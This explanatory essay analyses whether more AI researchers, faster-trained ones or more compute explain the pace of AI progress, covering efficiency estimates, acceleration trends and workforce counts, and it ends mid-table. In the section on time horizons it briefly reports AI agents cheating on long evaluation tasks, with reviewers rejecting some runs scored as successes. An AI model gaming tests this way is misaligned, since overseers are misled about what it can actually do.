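# Do more AI researchers, or faster-trained ones, explain the speed of AI progress?

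## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly and fairly steadily for about a decade. A handful of companies known as frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable ones. While their models improved, these companies also hired researchers quickly, bought far more computing power ("compute") and learned to get more out of each unit of it. Figures used in Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, imply that after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold.

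The speed of AI progress has three obvious possible explanations. The simplest is that more people do AI research, so the field tries more ideas. Another is that newcomers may now become useful researchers sooner, thanks to better courses, shared code or AI assistants, so the same number of people gets more done. The third is that AI improves fast mainly because the labs have so much more compute. All three could be partly true. It is hard to say how much each contributes, and much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "contributes".

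### Direct causes, and the people behind them

A new model can beat an old one for two direct reasons. Its developer may have used more training compute (the arithmetic operations used to train a model), or better methods that got more capability from each operation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a fixed level of capability requires. If last year's best model would take a third of the compute to train today, efficiency has tripled. In the paper's example, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

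Multiplying the two causes gives effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute} = A \times T,$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is training compute. A lab with ten times the compute and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. It can train the model it would have got by running the old recipe on thirty times as many operations.

The formula simplifies in at least two ways. First, $A$ as usually measured includes better training data as well as better algorithms, because both reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress compute doesn't explain, since much of it comes from better data. Millidge bases this on experience and doesn't give detailed evidence. Second, a single multiplier assumes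 that an improvement helps by the same factor in small and huge training runs. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points out in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) that some improvements help more as training runs grow.

The formula has no term for researchers. They act on the model mostly through $A$, by finding better architectures, training methods and data, though they also do the engineering that makes larger training runs possible. People and algorithms are therefore hard to credit separately, because researchers develop the algorithms.

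Besides the researchers themselves, the main possible explanation is experiment compute, the computing power that a lab spends on research runs rather than on the final training of a model it releases. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a small test can mislead. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Testing also takes a lot of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. So when efficiency goes up, the improvement may be due to cleverer or more numerous researchers, or to the same researchers running more and larger experiments.

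Compute is thus used in two ways here, to train models and to run experiments, and writers do not always say which they mean. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) observes that most treat "compute" as training compute, and some as experiment compute. Lately, compute is also used to run AI models that do research work themselves.

### Adding up contributions

Growth factors multiply, so it is awkward to divide credit among them. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that training compute grows 3.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 4.5 times, which together make effective compute grow about 16 times a year. Neither factor is a share of the 16, because 3.5 and 4.5 do not add up to it.

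Logarithms solve this problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Tripling every year is growth of ln 3, or about 1.10. In the Redwood example, training compute contributes ln 3.5, or 1.25, and algorithms contribute ln 4.5, or 1.50. The total is 2.76, the logarithm of roughly 16, and algorithms account for 55 percent of it. If people contribute only through algorithms, they account for at most 55 percent of progress on these figures, and part of that share is due to experiment compute.

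An output rarely grows at the same rate as an input, so an analyst also needs the elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate the elasticity for training compute. Their output is the time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes with a 50 percent success rate. They compare models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and get an elasticity of about 0.45. Doubling training compute with the same algorithms would then multiply the time horizon by $2^{0.45}$, an increase of roughly 37 percent.

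An input's contribution to growth is its elasticity times its log growth, so an input with a large elasticity contributes little if it barely grew.

### Why at all, why so fast, why faster

"What explains AI progress?" can mean at least three things: why progress happens at all, why it is as fast as it is, or why it has sped up. These questions can have different answers even when the facts are the same.

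In a hypothetical lab, yearly research output is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers times the square root of the number of chips used for experiments. Output therefore has an elasticity of one half with respect to each input.

| | Researchers | Chips | Output (year 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Year 2 | 110 | 4,000 | 2.10 |
| Year 3 | 220 | 16,000 | 5.93 |

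The lab needs researchers to produce anything, and with only a tenth of them it would lose about two thirds of its output. But they explain very little of the growth in output between years 1 and 2. Researchers contributed half of ln 1.1, or 0.05, and chips contributed half of ln 4, or 0.69, so researchers account for about 6 percent of the growth.

In year 3 the lab doubles its staff while chips quadruple as before. Growth rises from 0.74 to 1.04. Chips contributed 0.69 in both years, so the whole increase came from hiring, but chips still account for two thirds of year 3's growth. It is therefore correct to say of this lab that people were essential, that chips contributed most of the growth, and that hiring caused the acceleration.

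People arguing about real labs can easily confuse these questions. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that AI progress would "likely slow dramatically" if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. That seems right, though they offer it as a judgement rather than a measurement. The claim is about how much progress depends on people, and it could be true even if people explain only a small part of the growth, as in year 2 above. They also describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady, so it is not obvious that there is any acceleration to explain.

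### How research turns into efficiency

The invented lab leaves out something important: research results accumulate. Researchers who join this year start from everything that earlier researchers found. Economists describe this with an idea production function. In its general form,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(R, A),$$

where the left side is the amount by which efficiency improves per unit of time and $R$ is research effort, meaning human labour, experiment compute and lately AI labour, all rolled into one quantity. Two elasticities describe the function.

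The elasticity with respect to effort, $\varepsilon_R$, is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when a lab puts in one percent more effort at a given moment. It may well be below one, because people who work at the same time partly repeat each other's work or wait for each other. The elasticity with respect to efficiency already reached, $\varepsilon_A$, shows whether past improvements make further improvement easier or harder. Past discoveries help researchers make new ones, but researchers also make the easy discoveries first, which leaves the harder ones.

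What matters for the speed of progress is the percentage growth of efficiency, $f(R,A)/A$. One percent more effort raises that growth rate by $\varepsilon_R$ percent. One percent more efficiency lowers it by $1-\varepsilon_A$ percent, as long as $\varepsilon_A$ is below one. For progress to keep a steady pace the two effects have to cancel out, which gives

$$\varepsilon_R \, g_R = (1-\varepsilon_A)\, g_A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_A = r\, g_R \quad \text{with} \quad r = \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\varepsilon_A}.$$

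Here $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the logarithmic growth rates of efficiency and research effort, and $r$ is the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run when effort doubles. Estimates of $r$ for AI are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

When $\varepsilon_A$ is below one, a research workforce of constant size still makes progress, but its percentage gains shrink from year to year, so research effort must grow to keep up the pace. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort just to keep growth stable. If AI is similar, fast hiring can accompany steady progress because some of the hiring offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

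Compute appears twice, directly as $T$ and as experiment compute inside $R$. Headcount and skill are both in the human part of $R$. Quality-adjusted labour is headcount times average skill, so their growth rates add.

Hiring more researchers and training them faster differ in how long they can keep contributing to progress. Suppose a field doubles its headcount every year and nobody leaves. If newcomers take two years to become competent, a quarter of the field is competent at any moment, compared with half if they take one year. Cutting the training time from two years to one therefore doubles the competent workforce once, while hiring doubles it every year. For faster training to explain ten years of rapid progress, the time to competence would have to keep falling, or the skill people reach would have to keep rising.

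What goes into $R$ also matters a great deal. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the number of human researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort. That is reasonable when data are scarce, but Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that a count of researchers can miss growth in the computing resources used for experiments. Any gains from those resources then look like the work of the researchers.

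### Inputs that grow together

Yearly figures for the number of researchers, compute and efficiency all correlate with AI progress, so these correlations alone can't show which input explains its speed.

Whitfill and colleagues show the problem in algebra. In their main model, algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, not on researchers. In an appendix they add human labour and find that if labour and compute grow at similar rates, the equation for AI progress stays the same. They consider similar growth plausible because the same investment drives both. For example, a lab that raises several billion dollars spends it on both chips and staff.

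Different growth rates do not help much to separate the effects of staff and compute either, if both grow steadily. Ho and Whitfill put OpenAI's yearly logarithmic growth at about 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for compute, and they take efficiency to grow at about 1.1. The model then reproduces the record exactly whether only staff matter, with an $r$ of 1.1 divided by 0.85, or 1.29, or only compute matters, with an $r$ of 1.1 divided by 1.3, or 0.85. Any mixture of the two also fits exactly, with an $r$ in between. This is because quantities that grow by a constant percentage follow straight lines on a logarithmic chart, and one such line can be stretched to match another.

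Training compute rises along with the other factors, which makes their effects even harder to separate. If some improvements help only in large training runs, as Ho argues, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from larger runs rather than new research effort.

Separating the effects of the inputs requires a case where one departs from the common trend, such as a lab that hired heavily while it was short of chips. Such cases are few, and the data series are short. Erdil and colleagues report that, in the fields they studied, often no measure of research input predicts progress significantly better than assuming that input has no effect. That assumption is surely false, so the result mostly reflects the limits of the data. Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much they innovate. Cunningham and colleagues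 suggest a cheaper substitute, which is to ask managers at the labs how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Until someone does this, analysts have to rely on outside assumptions. The most common is that a lab spends its money sensibly, in which case an input's share of the research budget approximates its elasticity.

The first step is to measure progress, since every later estimate inherits the errors in $g_A$. The next is to count the people who do AI research and measure how quickly they become skilled, which together give the growth of quality-adjusted labour. Comparing that growth with the growth of efficiency gives an estimate of how much each doubling of researchers raises efficiency. That estimate is needed to divide the credit between people and compute. The division also depends on the assumption about budgets, so the next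 step is to test that assumption by asking whether extra researchers can make up for missing compute. AI agents come last because they are research labour that runs on compute, which blurs the line between the two.

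## Measuring how fast AI has improved

### Training compute

Training compute is the easier half of effective compute to measure, because analysts can often estimate it from a model's size and the amount of its training data. Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI estimate that training compute for frontier models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a factor of 4.1 a year for notable models, which compounds to more than a millionfold in ten years.

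The data are less complete after 2024. Labs often don't disclose their training compute, and they have moved effort into post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 had six months earlier, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse that. Epoch AI's Anson Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that developers publish too little about post-training to establish a trend. So the four-to-five-fold rate of compute growth describes 2010 to 2024 well but is quite possibly too high for 2025. An error in that rate would also distort estimates of algorithmic progress, because analysts count any improvement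 they don't attribute to compute as algorithmic.

### Two ways to estimate algorithmic progress

One way to measure AI progress is to fix a level of performance and track the compute needed to reach it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many models on a common capability scale, groups those of similar capability, and keeps only the models that used less compute than every earlier model in the group. If at least three remain, a line through them shows how fast the required compute fell.

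Estimates of the rate of progress are unreliable when they rest on only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from xAI, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a fivefold gain per month, or 244 million times a year. Distillation causes a subtler error, because developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and analysts usually count only the small model's compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its parent model's capabilities for 3 percent of the compute. Distillation saves compute for anyone who already has the large model, but it does not help a lab train a better large model.

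The alternative is to fit an equation to all the models at once. In its simplest form,

$$S = \beta\,(\ln T + g\,t) + \text{constant},$$

where $S$ is a model's score, $T$ its training compute, $t$ its release date and $g$ the yearly logarithmic growth of efficiency. The regression gives one coefficient for compute and one for time, and dividing the second by the first gives $g$. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted a more elaborate version to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy at predicting text halved about every eight months, which is a little under three times a year.

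Parker Whitfill pointed out a flaw in this approach in 2025. The equation treats all labs as equally good at any given date, and they clearly aren't. If a lab's methods are related to how much compute it uses, the regression can't tell the two apart. Let $c$ be the yearly log growth of compute, and suppose that a lab with one percent more compute than its contemporaries is $\delta$ percent more efficient. The regression then gives

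$$\hat g = \frac{g - \delta c}{1+\delta}$$

instead of $g$. Take a true gain of three times a year, compute growth of 4.1 times, and a $\delta$ of 0.3, perhaps because labs with good methods attract more money. The estimate comes out at 1.7 times a year. With a $\delta$ of −0.3, because labs with good methods get by on smaller training runs, it comes out at 8.8 times. Ho, who led the 2024 paper, accepts that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than it estimated, and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

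The table gives the main estimates, which Ho collected. One of them, by Aaron Scher (2025), uses the fixed-performance method. The ranges are 95 percent intervals unless marked otherwise.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Equation, pre-training only |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× | Equation |
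| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main result | 6× | 2× to 50× | Equation |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct check | 10× | 2× to 400× (spread of estimates) | Fixed performance |
| Scher | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) | Fixed performance, then judgement |
| Ho, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | Judgement, includes post-training |

Ho's best guess of tenfold a year is higher than the 2024 figure partly because it includes post-training, which the earlier paper left out. One part of post-training, teaching models to work through a problem at length before answering, may have had a large effect by itself. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that it improved early reasoning models' scores on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Ho is unsure of the best guess, though, and most of the other evidence gives lower numbers. A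 comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with about the same compute several years later, implies two to five times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates and arrives at about 2.5 times, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Its main input is the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score, rather than to train one.

It seems safe to say that efficiency has improved severalfold a year, but any more precise figure is shaky. The natural logarithm of a threefold gain is 1.10, and that of a tenfold gain is 2.30. Choosing one figure over the other can therefore change a comparison of efficiency with workforce growth by a factor of two.

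### A few ideas that gain from scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained models to test whether an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, as all of these methods assume. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which developers commonly used before it. The models were tiny by current standards, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

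They also removed newer components from a small Transformer to measure each one's contribution. Most of these components cut the compute needed by less than half. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, together gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale, but multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7. The improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying gains from separate papers exaggerates the total.

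The switch to the Transformer behaved differently from the rest, because its advantage grew with compute. For both designs, prediction error above an unavoidable minimum falls as a power of compute:

$$L - L_{\min} = k\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute $C$, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to $C^{0.093/0.067}$, or about $C^{1.39}$. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's grows as $C^{0.39}$, so it more than doubles with each tenfold increase in $C$. According to Ho, the efficiency gain in the first version of the paper was 6.3 times at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Extending the results to $10^{23}$ operations gave a total gain of over 20,000 times, or 2.23 times a year.

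Gundlach and colleagues have since revised the figures. The two measured gains are now 7.9 and 29 times, and the extrapolation stops at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, the total gain is 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year since 2012. Replacing the LSTM accounts for a factor of 352. "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 correction after which developers trained models on more data relative to their size, accounts for another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 percent of the gain in logarithms, and everything else in the reconstruction contributes a factor of 2.6.

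This is a large extrapolation from small experiments, since the LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ operations and the 2023 figure lies about five orders of magnitude beyond them. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, holding the curve fixed at $10^{16}$ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The share due to the two big changes was much more stable, and that share matters more for judging what researchers contributed. The team also ran no experiments on training data and did not study post-training.

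Scale-dependence also makes "the rate of algorithmic progress" ambiguous. If a lab trains the same kind of modern Transformer every year with more compute each time, the model's efficiency relative to LSTMs rises about 63 percent a year, by the paper's calculation, while its efficiency relative to a plain Transformer stays at a factor of two. The equation-fitting method would show steady algorithmic progress even though the lab hasn't invented anything.

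### The case for better data

Better data explains the progress of 2025 more naturally than extra scale does, because models improved a great deal that year while training compute apparently didn't grow much. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2, which has a nearly identical architecture and training setup. Qwen3 performs vastly better, and Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, and Qwen3 from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Labs also pay doctors, PhDs and other experts to write problems and worked answers, and they buy practice environments that imitate websites and software. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around a billion dollars in 2025, by Millidge's figures.

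As a direct test, Millidge proposed training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combining training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and scoring the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ operations, six years of data improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of recipe improvements cut it by a factor of 3.7.

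Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the period. This is well below 44 times, the product of the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7. The components in Gundlach's experiments likewise gave a smaller gain together than their separate gains implied. The yearly rate is also about half the 2024 estimate. Patel and Han give several reasons for this difference, including that some improvements help only in larger models and that other benchmarks would give different numbers.

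The experiment supports only part of Millidge's argument. Most of the newer datasets are better selections from the same archive of web pages, so the result shows the value of filtering, not of synthetic data or data from paid experts. Filtering may also help small models more than large ones, since small models have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. The relative importance of data and recipes could be quite different at frontier scale.

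*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) gives a sceptical account of the whole record. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a factor of ten, or about 30 percent a year. As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a recent open project that matches GPT-2 at about 1/600 of the cost. A plausible breakdown of that saving is factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from making code run faster on the chips and 8 from data. Without the hardware, this breakdown implies a gain of about 1.9 times a year. However, it is a consistency check that other numbers could pass too, and Byrnes stresses having no experience of training language models.

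### What kind of work produced the gains

These accounts imply very different roles for researchers. If most of the gain comes from two ideas whose benefits grow with scale, a larger workforce explains little of it. The paper that introduced the Transformer had eight authors and the Chinchilla paper had 22. Many more people tried ideas that failed, and nobody could have known beforehand which 30 authors would matter. But once the ideas were public, most of the measured efficiency gains up to 2023 came with larger training runs and didn't require a steady supply of new discoveries.

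Larger runs do need people, and efficiency figures tend to hide their work. Byrnes describes a lab that buys more chips and finds it can use only 40 percent of their power, down from 60, until its engineers bring the share back up to 60. From outside, the lab seems to have added compute without changing its methods. Patel and Han similarly note that much of the research on model design keeps huge training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. They think this benefit was worth more than the compute the research saved. Such work shows up in the growth of $T$ rather than $A$.

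If the gain comes mainly from data, a count of AI researchers leaves out people who contribute to it, such as the doctors who write medical questions and the contractors who build practice websites. Labs can expand this kind of work by spending more, without waiting for new researchers to learn the field. Millidge thinks it plausible that spending on data grows about as fast as spending on compute, but offers no figures to prove it. Researchers are still needed to choose and filter data, but they do this largely by running many comparisons, which uses experiment compute and may suit AI agents well.

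The case for headcount would be strongest if AI progress came from a steady flow of inventions, because more researchers would then find more of them. Byrnes guesses that such inventions yield a 30 percent gain each year, which is only about a quarter of a threefold yearly gain on a logarithmic scale. That guess could easily be too low, since labs keep their best methods secret. Still, the public evidence fits a few big ideas and a lot of data work and engineering better than a steady supply of new algorithms.

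### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives the clearest sign of acceleration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted a line with one bend to the best score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. The best score rose 8.3 points a year before the bend, on 8 April 2024, and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

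The date of the bend is uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. The fit rests on only 17 points, one for each model that ever held the top score. A bent line still beat a straight one in 80 to 90 percent of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion.

A second measure is the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports METR's figures, in which the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 (about 3.6-fold growth a year) and every 131 days counting from 2023 (about 7-fold). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days for the latest fit, as of October 2026, with an interval of 104 to 158. Some of the difference between the two periods depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows a doubling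 time since 2023 of 165 days on the older set of tasks, so changing the tasks made the recent trend look about a quarter faster.

Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures and found acceleration on three of the measures, the capabilities index, time horizons and a mathematics index. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted later results best, with progress two to three times faster among the reasoning models. Several smooth curves did nearly as well, so the acceleration may have been gradual. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts at unusual programming problems. Epoch suggests that labs haven't trained models for that setting, and warns that the other three measures focus heavily on mathematics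 and programming, where computers can check answers automatically.

The timing also doesn't perfectly fit the explanation that reasoning models caused the faster trend. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* places the start of that trend in February or March 2024, but OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, its first reasoning model, until September. Several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster trend. Epoch's analysis of time horizons put the change in October 2024, which fits the reasoning explanation better. There are too few models in the data to distinguish between dates seven months apart.

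Agreement between the two measures is not full confirmation either. *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that both may share a measurement error, because benchmarks and models develop in response to each other. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. If a higher score comes partly from that extra compute, an analyst who looks only at training compute will count that part of the improvement as a gain in efficiency.

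Taken at face value, a bend of this size would mean a big jump in algorithmic progress. If compute grew 4.1 times a year before 2024 and efficiency three times, the natural logarithm of effective compute rose by 2.51 a year. If the index rises in proportion to that logarithm, growth 1.85 times as fast requires a rise of 4.65 a year. With compute growing at its old pace, efficiency has to account for the remaining 3.24, which means growing about 26 times a year. That is within Ho's range but far above most estimates. More likely, the index exaggerates the change or heavier spending on answers accounts for part of it. A milder acceleration would still help explain why studies with newer models tend to find faster progress than the 2024 paper did.

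Progress may have sped up again since late 2025, at least at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of access to the company's staff and internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suspects that AI tools caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

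Epoch's public index shows less of a change. The top score rose from 154 in November 2025 to 166 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra held it, or about 14 or 15 points a year. That is close to the trend since 2024, though a comparison based on two scores is rough.

Time horizons can't settle the question because the current test can't reliably measure the best models. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and several leading models from 2026 have no published value. Cheating is another problem. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that had counted as successes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research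 are getting harder to measure as they improve.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. On this view, labs could expand reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, very quickly while it used little of their compute, but they can't keep doing so once it uses a sizeable share. The latest doubling time shows no slowdown yet, but it leaves out the newest models.

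An acceleration in 2024 would be hard to explain by hiring alone, since a steadily growing workforce produces only steady progress. For the research workforce to cause an acceleration, it would have had to start growing faster around then, or its members would have had to become more productive.

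## Counting the people who do AI research

The AI research workforce grows by about 6 percent a year when measured by papers, and by about 200 percent a year when measured by Anthropic's number of employees. Each measure has its own errors, but most of the gap comes from counting different groups of people.

### Occupations and published work

Government statistics on occupations don't separate AI researchers from other people in computing. The closest category in the US classification, last revised in 2018, is "computer and information research scientists". It also covers people who study databases, networks and computer security, and it probably misses many AI researchers. Frontier labs often give researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", and an employer could easily report someone with that title as a software developer. The official figure could therefore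 grow even if the number of AI researchers didn't.

Papers are easier to count than researchers. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. The total rose 6.3 percent in 2024 and an average of about 8.8 percent a year from 2013 to 2024. The survey defines AI broadly. Only about 34,000 of the 2024 papers deal with generative AI, and the rest include work on robotics, evolutionary computation and knowledge-based systems.

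Getting from papers to people takes two more numbers:

$$N = \frac{P \times a}{p},$$

where $N$ is the number of distinct authors, $P$ the number of papers, $a$ the average number of authors per paper and $p$ the average number of papers per author. Suppose papers increase by 6.3 percent, authors per paper by 3 percent and papers per author by 10 percent. The number of authors then falls by about half a percent, although the field published more. AI writing tools make this mistake more likely, because people who draft faster can publish more. A paper that an AI system wrote almost alone raises the count of papers without adding a researcher. Frontier labs cause the opposite error when they keep results secret, since their researchers then do work that no count of papers includes.

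Counting authors directly avoids part of the problem. Stanford HAI uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies people by the papers, datasets and models they produce. Zeki lists 220,520 "top AI authors and inventors" in the United States in 2025, followed by 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The 21 countries in the ranking have about 523,000 in total. China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country, isn't in the data. Healthcare and bioinformatics is one of the most common specialities, so many of these people apply AI to other subjects and do little to improve general-purpose models.

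National counts also change when people move between countries. According to the same survey, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017. That slows the growth of the American workforce but doesn't reduce the total number of people in the field.

### Conferences and doctorates

Sixteen major AI conferences drew 101,120 attendees in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and NeurIPS, the largest, accounted for about a quarter of them. A researcher who goes to three conferences counts three times in this total, and recruiters and students count too. Online attendance caused a spike at ICML, another large conference, in 2021. The total is also higher in odd years because ICCV, a computer vision conference that added 7,730 attendees in 2025, takes place only in those years.

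Conference submissions are no better than publications as a count of people, because both depend on how much each author writes. Authors also often resubmit rejected papers to the next conference, so one paper can appear in the totals two or three times within a year.

PhD graduates are at least individual people with research training. Fortune (2025) reports that American universities awarded 4,854 AI-relevant doctorates in mathematics and computer science in 2022, about 20 percent more than in 2014, which is growth of only 2.3 percent a year. Growth has since picked up. Stanford HAI finds 22 percent more new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024 than in 2022, or about 10 percent a year. The number of AI PhDs depends on who counts as an AI specialist. Inside Higher Ed reported that in one earlier year, 28 percent of new PhDs in computing fields in North America specialized in AI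 or machine learning.

However, the number of graduates measures how many people enter the field each year, not how many work in it. A field of 10,000 people that gains 1,000 graduates and loses 300 people a year grows by 7 percent in the first year, even if the number of graduates never changes. Many researchers also don't have a doctorate. Among the American authors and inventors in the Zeki data, only 42 percent have one.

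The supply of graduates may shrink in a few years. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers the United States and Canada, found that computer science departments admitted 15 percent fewer new doctoral students in 2025. Admissions fell even though applications to doctoral programmes in computing rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025 in the departments the association tracked. Some of that increase may come from people applying to more places. A doctorate takes about five years, so the smaller intake would reduce the number of graduates around 2030 and has no bearing on progress so far.

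### The move from universities to industry

For years, companies took a rising share of new AI PhDs. Fortune reports that 70 percent of graduates in AI-relevant fields from American universities went into the private sector in 2023, a far larger share than two decades earlier. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*, a blog post about a Stanford survey, puts the peak for the United States and Canada at 77 percent in 2022. By 2024, industry's share had fallen to 62.75 percent, while 31.59 percent of graduates took academic jobs, according to Stanford HAI.

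Industry still hired about the same number of new AI PhDs, though. For every 100 in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and industry hired 62.75 percent of those 122, or about 77, the same as in 2022. The extra graduates went to universities. Stanford HAI describes the share going to industry as flat, but its percentages fit a flat number of people better.

The frontier labs' staff doubled or tripled annually in those two years, while the number of new PhDs stayed constant. A small company could in principle have grown that fast by hiring a much larger share of the graduating class, but the labs more likely hired mainly people who already worked elsewhere or people without an AI doctorate.

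### Staff at the frontier labs

The labs don't publish regular staff figures, so the available numbers come from scattered reports. The earliest figure for OpenAI comes from a tax filing in Epoch AI's records. The Information, a technology news site, reported on hiring at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023. Palazzolo and Muppidi's *OpenAI* (2025) gives a later total alongside the company's organisation chart.

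The 2026 figures for OpenAI come from the Financial Times, as reported in Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026*. Tetley (2026) reported the same plan in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*. The 2026 evidence for Anthropic is weaker because it comes from Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, on an anonymous website.

| Company | Date | Staff | Source |
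|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016 | 52 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | The Information |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | The Information |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | More than 3,000 | Palazzolo and Muppidi |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | 4,500 | Republic World |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 (plan) | 8,000 | Republic World |
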